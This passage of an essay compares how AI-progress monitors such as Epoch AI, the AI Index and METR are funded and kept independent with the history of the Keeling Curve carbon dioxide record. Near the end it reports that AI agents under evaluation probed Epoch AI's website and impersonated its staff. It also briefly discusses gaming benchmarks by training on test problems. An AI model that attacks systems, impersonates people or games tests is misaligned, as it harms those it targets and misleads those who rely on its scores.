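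An insider's figure is still better evidence than an outsider's guess, since Anthropic knows how many chips it used and for how long. Evaluators with access to its staff and records could confirm the number, but Epoch AI can add very little to its database from an upper limit on the compute used for unnamed models. Epoch AI would need the compute for each model and how Anthropic counted the operations. Nesov's estimate assumed a number format in which an H100 chip performs about twice as many operations per second as in the more usual one, so two careful people could start from the same correct count of chip-hours and reach totals that differ by a factor of two.

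## Paying for the record and keeping it going

Car and oil companies paid for some of Charles David Keeling's earliest carbon dioxide measurements through the Southern California Air Pollution Foundation, which they had set up to study smog. In 1954 Samuel Epstein, Keeling's research director at Caltech, asked the foundation for money to survey carbon dioxide around the state. The American Institute of Physics traces the funding from that request into this century and describes a crisis every decade or so. AI monitors have had an easier start, though nearly all of Epoch AI's donations come from a single foundation.

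### Almost closed at the age of five

The International Geophysical Year paid for the first analyzer at Mauna Loa but was due to last only 18 months. By November 1958, less than eight months after the first reading, too little money remained to continue the measurements. The chemist Hans Suess asked Roger Revelle to give Keeling about $10,000 that Revelle had set aside for Suess's work on carbon-14. Suess planned to ask the Atomic Energy Commission to support his laboratory instead. Keeling then won a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research.

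In 1960 Keeling published the first evidence that carbon dioxide was rising. Three years later Congress cut the science agencies' budgets, and the Weather Bureau had to stop paying for research that did not bear directly on forecasting. Keeling gave up his expensive monitoring in Antarctica. The staff at Mauna Loa heard that the observatory would probably close, which would have ended the carbon dioxide program too. The program needed roughly $100,000 a year, and Keeling and his allies eventually got enough from the NSF to continue.

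The budget cuts came in 1963 and the gap in the record runs from February to May 1964, so histories of the program date this crisis to either year. The Scripps CO2 Program attributes a temporary shutdown to the cuts, while the American Institute of Physics reports that the analyzer broke down despite the staff's long hours of work. Both explanations can be right, since a short-staffed station takes longer to repair an instrument. Keeling used the breakdown to argue for a full-time technician.

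Keeling wrote in his 1998 autobiography, as quoted by Hawaiʻi Public Radio, that long series of environmental measurements have "no particular priority in the funding world."

### Routine work that no agency wanted

In 1965 a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended monitoring carbon dioxide for at least the next several decades. The recommendation brought in the bare minimum of funding for a few years, but by 1970 severe cuts threatened the program again. The environmental movement then helped, and federal money for a new budget category, "Global Monitoring of Climatic Change", doubled twice between 1971 and 1975. In 1973 a unit of NOAA took over the observatory, which had again been at risk of closing, and paid for it from a budget for "inadvertent climate modification."

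Once NOAA was taking its own measurements, officials at NOAA and the NSF wanted NOAA to take over all the measurements. The NSF's job was to fund new discoveries, and its officials told Keeling that they would not pay for "routine monitoring" indefinitely. They once asked him to separate his program's basic research from its routine work so that another agency could pay for the routine work. He never replied. In 1979 a reviewer who grudgingly supported one of his proposals compared carbon dioxide monitoring to motherhood, and added that the monitoring seemed even more expensive. Keeling demanded extreme accuracy and complained angrily when money ran short, and some officials would have preferred to continue the record without him.

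At the start of 1981, Keeling seemed to have run out of sponsors. The NSF had decided to end its support, and NOAA was preparing to push him aside. The director of Scripps appealed to Edward Frieman, who ran energy research at the Department of Energy, and Frieman agreed to pay. Ronald Reagan became president that January, and his appointees soon announced that they would end the department's carbon dioxide monitoring. Al Gore, then a congressman, held a hearing on the cuts in March. After months of unwelcome publicity, the administration let the monitoring continue.

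The department's support came with conditions. The Scripps CO2 Program describes a "mandated convergence" with NOAA and a requirement to make two discoveries a year from the record. In *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve*, Morgan and Keeling (2025) instead attribute the demand for discoveries to a manager at the NSF. Whoever made the demand misjudged how such a record produces discoveries. In the mid-1990s Keeling and his colleagues reported that land in the northern hemisphere was absorbing more carbon than expected, and that the growing season there had become longer. Detecting the change in the growing season required decades of routine readings.

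Managers at the Department of Energy soon tried to hand Keeling's work to NOAA, but NOAA was short of money too. After months of negotiation, NOAA took over some of the administration and the department kept paying. Three agencies were working together at the time to consolidate the measurements, and the Scripps CO2 Program considers this period the most serious threat it has faced. Its freedom to look for money elsewhere helped it survive. In 1982, for example, it received a grant from the Electric Power Research Institute, which the electricity industry funds. A chart in Morgan and Keeling's article shows 11 sources of money over the program's history, including the oil company BP.

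The American Institute of Physics puts the annual sum at stake in all these disputes at barely $200,000.

### Half the budget disappears

Under Ralph Keeling, the program was receiving about $700,000 a year from the NSF and the Department of Energy when the NSF stopped paying in 2010. He cut staff, got a sensor for Mauna Loa from the monitoring company Earth Networks, and kept going on about $350,000 a year, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*. The $100,000 that the program needed in 1963 was worth about $760,000 in 2013 by the US consumer price index. The program had less than half that to spend in 2013, although its curve was by then common in textbooks.

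Scripps appealed to the public in July 2013 and received only a few small donations. In October it tried again on Twitter. On Christmas Eve, Ralph Keeling posted a letter asking for help, and he told Chemistry World he was about $400,000 short for 2014. He said any of the agencies could easily see the program as somebody else's problem. NOAA was the closest match, but its monitoring division's budget had shrunk by 12% since 2011, and NOAA had already stopped monitoring at ten sites. The division's director, Jim Butler, could offer only moral support. He also thought NOAA could not simply absorb the Scripps stations, because the second network's independence was valuable.

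Selling the measurements had not worked either. In 2011 Earth Networks announced a worldwide network of 100 greenhouse gas stations, expecting climate regulation to create customers for the data. Two years later Congress had lost interest in such regulation, the company was running 25 stations, and its president said it had no significant customers.

Eric and Wendy Schmidt donated to the program in September 2014, when Eric was executive chairman of Google. Scientific American's *"Keeling Curve" CO2-Monitoring Project Draws a Decent Donation* reports that they gave $500,000 over five years. That was $100,000 a year, less than a third of even the reduced budget. In an update quoted by the blogger Rabett (2015), Ralph Keeling named the Department of Energy and the NSF as the other main supporters, so the NSF had resumed its support. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography described the program's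 finances as "relatively secure", but only "for the next few years."

### A lava flow and two budget requests

The eruption of Mauna Loa in November 2022 stopped the measurements more suddenly than any budget cut, but it did less damage to the record. The two programs had enough people and equipment to set up on Maunakea, about 21 miles to the north, within weeks, whereas Keeling had no second site in Hawaii to switch to in 1964. NOAA's published series uses the Maunakea readings from December 2022 until early July 2023, so it has a figure for every month.

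Those resources now depend on an annual political fight. NOAA's carbon dioxide measurements belong to its Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research, which President Donald Trump's administration has twice asked Congress to close. In March 2025, before the first request, the cost-cutting group led by Elon Musk recommended canceling the lease on the Hilo office that maintains the Mauna Loa instruments, according to Outlook Business' *Climate Watchers Fret Over Trump's Cut to Sciences*. That June the administration published a budget document for fiscal year 2026 with no money for climate research, according to Eos, an earth science magazine. Office of Senator Cantwell's *Details on OAR Eliminations* (2025) includes the Boulder laboratory and all four of NOAA's baseline observatories in its list of proposed eliminations, so NOAA would have lost the calibration work along with the stations.

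In January 2026, both chambers of Congress passed a budget that largely rejected the science cuts, according to Eos (2026). The administration requested the same cuts for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested for all of NOAA | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Request for the research office | Close it | Close it |
| House of Representatives | Passed the final law on January 8, 2026 | A committee's bill would keep the office with 2% less money |
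| Senate | Passed the final law on January 15, 2026 | A committee's draft would keep the office with about the same money |
| Result | $6.1 billion for NOAA; Congress kept the office but moved some of its programs to the National Weather Service | Still undecided in mid-November 2026 |

The total for 2026 comes from the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). The House committee's bill for 2027 would also direct NOAA not to close or merge the office's laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). The Senate committee released its draft in November, six weeks into the fiscal year the draft covers. Gerard (2026) notes in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*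 that both chambers must still pass a bill and the president must sign it.

Money in an approved budget can still arrive late. In April 2026 a pause in federal grants forced the Global Monitoring Laboratory to send some staff home without pay until the funds came through on April 16, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*. Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa averaged about 431 ppm that month, according to Scientific American's *Carbon dioxide levels in the atmosphere just hit a 'depressing' new record* (2026). NOAA's workforce has also shrunk by about a tenth since fiscal 2024, from some 12,200 full-time positions to just over 11,000.

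Congress has defended the research office mainly for reasons other than carbon dioxide. At the April hearing, Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, objected to cuts in grants for warnings of extreme weather, after floods in his state had killed 135 people the previous July. The carbon dioxide record probably benefits from sharing an office with research that protects voters from floods and tornadoes. NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, told the hearing that the plan would move much of the office's internal research to other parts of the agency. If Congress accepted that plan, storm research could survive the move but carbon dioxide monitoring might not, because the administration's proposal does not fund the monitoring network. Other long-running measurements face the same uncertainty. Congress also rescued a federally funded ocean research network in 2026,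 and Mulkey (2026), in *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not*, asks which programs it will save next.

Closing NOAA's program could also end the Scripps one. NOAA gives Scripps an annual grant, and its staff run the Mauna Loa Observatory, collect air samples for Scripps and maintain buildings at remote stations. Morgan and Keeling expected the proposed cuts would probably make it impossible to keep the Keeling Curve up to date. Although the two records are separate enough to check each other, their funding is much less separate. Ralph Keeling told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that his father could turn to the NSF in 1963, but the NSF now faces cuts too. He has started the Keeling Curve Foundation to build support for long-term measurements of many kinds. Revkin, in *A Vital Challenge*, attributes this effort to the unreliability of federal money.

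### Where Epoch AI's money comes from

Epoch AI publishes its donations of $70,000 or more, so anyone can add them up:

| Donor | Date | Purpose, if not general support | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | June 2022 | | $1,960,000 |
| | February 2023 | | $188,558 |
| | April 2023 | | $6,922,565 |
| | April 2024 | | $4,132,488 |
| | March 2025 | Improving the FrontierMath benchmark | $70,000 |
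| | April 2025 | | $8,500,000 |
| | March 2026 | Public tracker of data centers | $2,740,000 |
| | July 2026 | Computing costs | $600,000 |
| | October 2026 | | $22,732,096 |
| **Coefficient Giving, total** | | | **$47,845,707** |
| Survival & Flourishing Fund | 2026 (two gifts) | | $646,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | January 2025 | | $600,000 |
| Likith Govindaiah | January 2025 | | $400,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | January 2025 | Pilot for a new benchmark | $200,000 |
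| Sentinel Bio | 2024 and 2025 | Tracking AI models for biology | $165,000 |
| Girish Sastry | December 2025 | Robotics research | $100,000 |
| Carl Shulman | March 2023 | | $100,000 |
| **All donors** | | | **$50,056,707** |

Coefficient Giving's share is therefore:

47,845,707 ÷ 50,056,707 = 95.6%

The huge October grant is not the main reason for this. Before that month, Coefficient Giving had already provided 93% of the total.

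The true share of Epoch AI's income is lower, because the table leaves out some of that income. Epoch AI does not list smaller donations individually, and gives no amount for a Schmidt Sciences grant toward a set of unsolved mathematics problems. (Morgan and Keeling's chart also lists Schmidt Sciences as a funder of the Scripps program, so it is one of the few funders the two kinds of monitor share.) Epoch AI names clients that have paid for its work, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the EU's AI Office and the hedge fund Bridgewater, but not what they paid. It also invests some of its money in chip and AI stocks, as part of a wider portfolio, and does not give the returns.

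These omissions would have to be large to lower Coefficient Giving's share much. Epoch AI would need to have received another $9.8 million from other sources since 2022 for the share to fall to 80%, or another $46 million, almost as much as all the listed donations together, for it to fall to half.

Epoch AI does not say what period the October 2026 grant covers, but its earlier grants allow a rough estimate. Coefficient Giving provided $11.84 million over the 18 months from April 2025 to September 2026, or about $7.9 million a year. If Epoch AI kept spending at that rate, $22.7 million would last nearly three years, or less if the group grew. At the Scripps program's 2013 budget of $350,000, and ignoring inflation, the same grant would pay for 65 years of carbon dioxide measurements, almost the whole length of the Keeling Curve so far. The comparison is a little unfair to Epoch AI, which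 tracks much more than one quantity and competes with AI companies for staff. Still, the amount of money is clearly not Epoch AI's difficulty at present.

### The AI Index's budget

The AI Index's finances are harder to examine because its costs are difficult to separate from those of its parent institute at Stanford, which relies mainly on gifts. The Index is probably cheap to produce, since it has a small staff and uses data collected by others. The university also gives it a home that doesn't depend on a single grant, much as Scripps gave Keeling a salary and a laboratory while his project money came and went.

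Epoch AI publicly lists the AI Index among its clients for 2024 and 2025. The two worked together on a report about the cost of developing AI and on an investigation of AI applications. Epoch AI doesn't say how much the Index paid.

The Index also faces an indirect financial risk. If Coefficient Giving stopped its grants and Epoch AI had to close its database, the Index would lose its count of notable models, one of its best-known series, and would have to find a new supplier or hire people to count the models. Coefficient Giving therefore supports part of both AI monitors, just as NOAA supports part of both carbon dioxide records.

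### Why nobody wants to pay for the same measurement again

Morgan and Keeling explain that funders like exciting, groundbreaking work, and that a long-term measurement is by definition something somebody has done before. A funder's reluctance is easy to understand in any single year, because another year of readings costs about as much as the first but makes a 50-year record only 2% longer. A missing year is much more serious, because it leaves a permanent gap, but a funder who judges each proposal by its new results has no good way to count that loss.

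Science administrators also tend to divide responsibility by region or field, with separate programs for areas such as the Arctic and water quality. Morgan and Keeling find it increasingly hard to get sponsors to take responsibility for a global measurement, and they think the curve's fame can make this worse. Since everyone can use the data no matter who pays, each agency can hope that another will step in. According to the Scripps CO2 Program, Charles David Keeling found it easier to get good reviews of his proposals from other scientists than to keep his funding as the agencies' priorities shifted.

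So far, AI monitors have hardly had this problem. Donors gave 92% of the money in Epoch AI's list as general support, which the group can spend on maintaining its database. Keeling, by contrast, spent decades describing routine work as research projects to get grants for it. AI also changes so quickly that an update often contains news. A new model's test scores may surprise even specialists, whereas a new reading from Mauna Loa usually confirms what everyone expected.

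AI data also have buyers. Investors and energy companies want to know how fast computing will grow, and Epoch AI aims to charge them at least as much as industry consultants would. It puts any profit into its mission, mainly public research. Earth Networks hoped to find such customers for its greenhouse gas data but never did.

Funders' preference for new projects could still become a problem. The donors who specified a purpose mostly chose something new, such as a benchmark, a data center tracker or research on robots. Sentinel Bio comes closest to an exception, since it paid for tracking biological models in both 2024 and 2025. No listed donor has earmarked money for keeping the historical figures for training compute up to date. General support can cover that work for now, but if compute comes to seem a poor guide to AI progress, donors may prefer to fund a newer measure. The old series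 would then need a sponsor for much the same reason Keeling's did, because its value would lie in its length.

After an interruption, Epoch AI's staff could use documents to add most of the missing models to the compute database, but they could not run all the missed tests. Companies withdraw old models from sale, and outsiders can then no longer test them. A two-year pause in testing could therefore leave a lasting gap in the Epoch Capabilities Index even if the compute database recovered.

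### Three ways to run out of money

To see how the number of funders affects the risk, suppose each funder has a 10% chance of stopping in any given year, independently of the others.

| Funders of equal size | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 19% | 1% |
| Three | 27% | 0.1% |

With more funders, a monitor faces more frequent crises, but each is less likely to shut it down. The Scripps program fits this pattern. Its directors spent a great deal of time on emergencies, and Ralph Keeling lost half of his budget after 2010, yet lack of money has interrupted the Mauna Loa record only once, in 1964. The table is too optimistic about Scripps, though, because the program's main funders do not decide independently. Congress funds the NSF, NOAA and the Department of Energy on the basis of a president's request, so a president who dislikes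 climate research can try to cut all three at once. A private gift such as the Schmidts' is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on that process.

NOAA's program depends on one government, but many people take part in that government's funding decision. The administration has to publish its request, members of Congress hold hearings, and both chambers vote. In 1981 and 2026, supporters of the threatened scientists had time to object, and both times Congress helped keep the measurements going. But the scientists must win the argument for funding every year, and staff leave in the meantime. An experienced analyst who leaves during a budget dispute may not come back when Congress restores the money. There are few graduate students who might replace those who leave, and Morgan and Keeling estimate that fewer than 30 people in the world do this kind of sustained carbon dioxide measurement.

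Epoch AI is in the first row of the table. The chance that Coefficient Giving stops funding it may be much lower than the 10% I assumed for each funder. The large grant of October 2026 also gives Epoch AI time to look for other funding.

But a private foundation can change its priorities without a hearing or a vote, and no other listed donor has given as much as 2% of the total. Epoch AI's investments offer limited protection. Gains on chip and AI stocks would help if the industry kept booming, but a slump could shrink the group's reserves just as donors were losing interest in AI. Whether a dominant donor or a paying client could influence the findings is a separate question.

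A record can be trustworthy even when it is young and its future is insecure. In 1963 the Keeling Curve, the carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa, was five years old, and its director could not be sure it would continue for another year. Epoch AI, founded in 2022, has reached a similar age with far more money. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because the Keeling Curve is a series that survived. The American Institute of Physics notes that other important series of routine measurements stopped when a funder withdrew. The Keeling Curve had a director who fought for it for almost half a century, and a son who was willing to take over after him.

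## Staying independent of those being measured

Epoch AI gets most of its money from a foundation that doesn't build AI, but some of its clients do build it, and one of them paid for its best-known test. Taking money from the party it measures threatens a monitor's independence. So does needing that party's permission to take or publish a reading, or belonging to a government that dislikes the results. The carbon dioxide programs have had trouble mainly with their government, and the AI monitors mainly with companies.

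### A mathematics test that OpenAI owned

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, its mathematics test for AI models, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and the best models of the time could solve at most 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's involvement in the test became public the same day, in a footnote to the fifth version of Epoch AI's paper. In the footnote, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support but did not mention who owned the problems or who could see them.

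Epoch AI gave those details in January 2025, after complaints. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the group had approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems on these terms:

- OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them and their solutions, apart from the solutions to a planned set of 50.
- Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
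- Epoch AI could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose publicly that OpenAI was involved.

Before announcing the test in November, Epoch AI asked for permission to disclose that a leading AI developer had paid for it. Epoch AI received permission in time for the o3 announcement, so for about six weeks readers could not have known about the funding.

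Many of the mathematicians did not know either. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. The LessWrong user meemi, who publicized the complaint, wrote in *All of meemi's Comments + Replies* that some would have turned the job down if they had known an AI company was the sponsor.

OpenAI's contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so the contract does not excuse its silence. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, later admitted that the group had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. Tamay Besiroglu, another founder, wrote that Epoch AI should have "pushed harder" for the right to disclose the partnership from the start.

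### How far to trust the o3 score

A developer that holds a test's problems and answers can raise its score by training a model on the problems, or on similar ones written for the purpose. It can also try several versions of a model on the test and announce the one that does best. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally.

OpenAI's later denial went further than that agreement. A user called bruce included the statements from both sides in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. An OpenAI employee wrote there that the company had not trained on FrontierMath or on data aimed at it. The employee added that the company had downloaded the test long after finalizing o3's training data and had looked at the results only after choosing which version of o3 to announce.

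The denial is plausible. Even meemi, who had raised the complaint, thought there had been too little time for the test to influence o3, since work on the problems had started only around September. But outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for it. Besiroglu had mentioned a safeguard, a holdout set of problems kept back from OpenAI, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, then clarified that the set was still in development. Glazer believed OpenAI's reported score but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set.

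Epoch AI planned a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Such a set could expose gross cheating but not a modest advantage. A model that can really solve 25.2% of such problems would get 12.6 out of 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of:

√(50 × 0.252 × 0.748) = 3.1

A model that can solve 25% of FrontierMath's problems would get between about 7 and 19 of the 50 right roughly 19 times out of 20. A model that could solve only 2% would get about one right, and Epoch AI would notice immediately. But a model that could solve 18% would get about nine right, and a model that can solve 25% could easily score that low by bad luck. The comparison also works only if the 50 problems are as hard as the others. It takes care to ensure this because FrontierMath's problems vary greatly in difficulty. Glazer put the easier ones at the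 level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

A monitor's reputation can suffer even when nobody has cheated. If o3's score was honest, OpenAI still had an advantage over its rivals, because in June 2025 it remained the only AI company with access to the FrontierMath problems. Sevilla acknowledged in his account of Epoch AI that this had "diminished confidence" in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models.

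### What Epoch AI changed

In January 2025 Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. In June, Sevilla also promised that Epoch AI would keep ownership of future benchmarks, name their funders when it released them, and give AI companies equal access, either by publishing a benchmark or by letting any company use it for a fee. The promise of equal access did not cover an extra tier of harder FrontierMath problems, because OpenAI had already commissioned it.

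OpenAI is a client of Epoch AI again in 2026, and this time the relationship is public. Epoch AI lists an audit of FrontierMath's data and work on a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems, its collection of unsolved problems. Using unsolved problems removes one of the old risks, because there are no answers for a sponsor to hold. If the verifier is a program that checks proposed solutions, it could create a different risk. A developer with private access to it could have a model make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that pass. Epoch AI's list does not include the projects' terms, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's competitors have the same access.

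Before taking on a partner, Epoch AI also asks whether it will have full control over anything it publishes from the work, so that it can say what it believes to be true regardless of who paid. Sevilla's list of questions from June 2025 was otherwise very similar but did not include this one. This rule on editorial independence is worth having, but it would not have prevented the FrontierMath dispute, because Epoch AI was always free to publish its test results. The dispute arose because OpenAI owned the problems and had a say over disclosure, which the newer promises address more directly.

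### Clients who compete with one another

OpenAI is one of several AI companies and investors on Epoch AI's list of clients and collaborators:

| Organization | Year | Work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024–25 | Developing FrontierMath |
| | 2026 | FrontierMath data audit; Open Problems verifier |
| Google DeepMind | 2024–25 | Joint report |
| | 2025 | Model evaluations |
| | 2026 | Testing its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath |
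| xAI | 2025 | Model evaluations |
| Anthropic | 2024 | Small pilot for a new benchmark |
| Blitzy | 2025 | Software engineering evaluations |
| Bridgewater's AIA Labs | 2025–26 | Consultations |
| Sequoia Capital Global Equities | 2025 | Research on trends in reinforcement learning |

The list may leave out projects worth less than $30,000, but it includes four of the companies whose models Epoch AI ranks and whose training compute it estimates.

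Having several rival clients is safer than having one. If Epoch AI favored OpenAI in its rankings, Google and Anthropic would have a reason to object and the expertise to find the error. But their rivalry doesn't protect against a bias that would benefit them all. AI companies and their investors generally benefit when people expect rapid progress, and so does Epoch AI, which holds part of its portfolio in chip and AI stocks. It holds these stocks because they would bring in more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. That makes sense as a hedge, but it gives a group that publishes estimates of chip sales a financial interest in the chip industry. Publishing the size of the holdings would let readers judge how much this matters.

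Epoch AI's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, might also welcome a steep trend. It doesn't develop AI, but it funds a great deal of work on the risks of AI, which looks more urgent if AI is improving quickly. Epoch AI's donors and corporate clients may disagree about what to do, but both could be more comfortable with an estimate that is too high than with one that is too low, so readers can't rely on their influence to cancel out.

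Some evidence suggests that Epoch AI resists this pressure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a report from November 2026 in which the group tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, though the first two lead its capabilities index. This result was unflattering to both companies. Free access to the data is a stronger safeguard, because skeptics can redo the calculations.

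Epoch AI does not lobby or recommend policies, and Sevilla describes its staff as split on whether AI will benefit society. Two founders' later careers fit that description. Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers and how to control them. Besiroglu left with three other employees to start Mechanize, a company that produces data for automating work. A staff with such different views would probably resist attempts to slant the results toward one side. The departures also show that people who measure AI trends can go on to found companies that depend on those trends. Epoch AI says it may negotiate a fair price with staff who want to make money from work they did there.

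### The AI Index's ties to industry

The AI Index has a co-founder of Anthropic and four other people from companies on its steering committee, so it takes guidance from businesses that it covers. Companies also supply much of its data. Two of these suppliers, GitHub and LinkedIn, belong to Microsoft, which sells AI products, and a third, McKinsey, advises businesses on using AI.

These ties give companies little control over individual numbers, such as the count of notable models, which depends on Epoch AI's decisions. Companies could more plausibly influence what goes into the report, which is over 400 pages long, and which findings come first. The Index also assumes that companies report their benchmark scores accurately, which suits the companies. The small staff may have had no alternative, but readers would have less reason to wonder whether companies influenced that choice if nobody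 on the committee worked for an AI developer.

### Why oil money did little harm at Scripps

The Scripps program has also taken money from organizations with a stake in its results, including BP and the Electric Power Research Institute. The oil and electricity industries both had good reason to dislike a record of rising carbon dioxide, but nobody seriously argues that their money made the program understate the rise. The institute later worked with Epoch AI on a report about the power needed to train AI.

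The main reason is that donors such as BP could not lower the carbon dioxide level at Mauna Loa or decide which air reached the intake. BP could have stopped paying, but the program had ten other sources of money over the years. If someone at Scripps had altered the readings to please a donor, the Scripps series would have drifted away from NOAA's, and any laboratory with a well-calibrated analyzer could have shown which series was wrong.

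OpenAI had much more control over FrontierMath than BP had over the Scripps measurements. For BP to have had the same control, it would have had to own the reference gases, know their exact composition, and keep Scripps from naming it as the sponsor until the day it announced a record result from a sample of its own air. A sponsor's money is a much greater threat to independence when the sponsor also controls the measuring instrument, whatever anyone's intentions.

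Scripps also had little room to select its findings. It measured the same gas every month, and a missing month would have been obvious, so it had to publish every result. Epoch AI regularly changes what it studies, as its director acknowledges, and nobody would notice if it decided not to do a study. Disclosing sponsors doesn't solve this problem, but general donations help because they let the group choose its own subjects.

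### Readings that need the company's consent

NOAA needs permission to put a station on someone's land, but oil companies do not have to approve its readings. A country that refused to host a station could not hide its emissions for long, because winds would carry them to stations elsewhere. Morgan and Keeling therefore list independent checks on emissions as one use of a global network.

Epoch AI can do something similar with AI models that are on sale by testing them as a customer would. But an outsider needs a company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, or to learn how the company trained it and how much the company's own researchers rely on AI.

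In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a team from METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, the kind of access its own employees have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

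Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not simply publishing everything. Some of the information could help people with bad intentions, and some of it, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The company also wants its evaluators to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. (Under such a rule, Epoch AI might have to sell some of its AI stocks before it could evaluate a listed company such as Google.)

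A report from November 5 shows how this kind of access works. METR's staff were at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, mostly to analyze the data.

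METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The measure behind the estimate was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Recent growth compared with earlier growth |
|---|---|
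| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR also guessed that AI itself caused most of the current speedup, perhaps 80%, but called this guess very uncertain.

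Outsiders cannot properly check these judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

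The right to redact was broader here than in Anthropic's October announcement, covering any information that was not already public instead of only certain categories. METR started this assessment two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference, so later reports could be more open.

METR's terms were still better than Epoch AI's had been for FrontierMath. Readers of METR's report know that evidence is missing, and roughly what kind, whereas the first readers of the FrontierMath paper didn't know that OpenAI was involved. But METR's readers still can't examine the missing evidence themselves. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another careful team might have reached a different conclusion from the same files. NOAA, by contrast, publishes even the data from the hours it leaves out of its averages.

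Before METR's report appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments that others can't examine. Cotra supports using outside evaluators but worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could verify. METR lacked the agreed rules that accountants use to check a company's books, so it had to decide what would count as evidence of faster progress as well as look for it.

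Even with access, evaluators may get results that others can't repeat. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators' methods are too inconsistent for easy comparison, and that repeating a test may require a copy of the model. An evaluator may also have to test the software around a model, since good software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

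Anthropic has compared METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison fits the daily work, and METR publishes more than bank examiners usually do. But American bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't send them away, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. An invited evaluator might hesitate to publish something that could end the arrangement, even without a threat from the company. A law could remove this weakness, and Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and access.

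Unlike carbon dioxide, AI systems can also interfere with a monitor themselves. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that in October, during another organization's evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, but did not gain access to private data.

### A record without a press release

NOAA doesn't depend on the companies whose emissions it helps to track, but it belongs to a government with its own views on climate change. In May 2025 the monthly average at Mauna Loa passed 430 ppm for the first time, and Scripps announced the record on the morning of June 5. NOAA usually issues a press release for the annual peak. *Atmospheric CO2 buildup broke another record in May* (Harvey, 2025) reported that NOAA had not issued one by 12:30 that afternoon, though it had posted the news on X and Facebook with links to the data on its website.

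NOAA's communications director did not immediately reply to Harvey's questions, so the reason is unclear. Political caution is an obvious suspicion, since the administration was trying to end NOAA's climate research at the time. The missing press release affected only publicity. NOAA's staff had taken the measurements as usual, and anyone could download them. Scripps, which is part of a university, also included NOAA's average of 430.5 ppm in its own announcement.

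Officials would find it much harder to change the figure itself. If they had taken 1 ppm off NOAA's average for May 2025, for example, it would have been 0.7 ppm below Scripps's instead of 0.3 ppm above, and scientists would have asked why. They would also have had to change the hourly readings and flask measurements to match, and readings from stations in other countries would still have contradicted the new figure.

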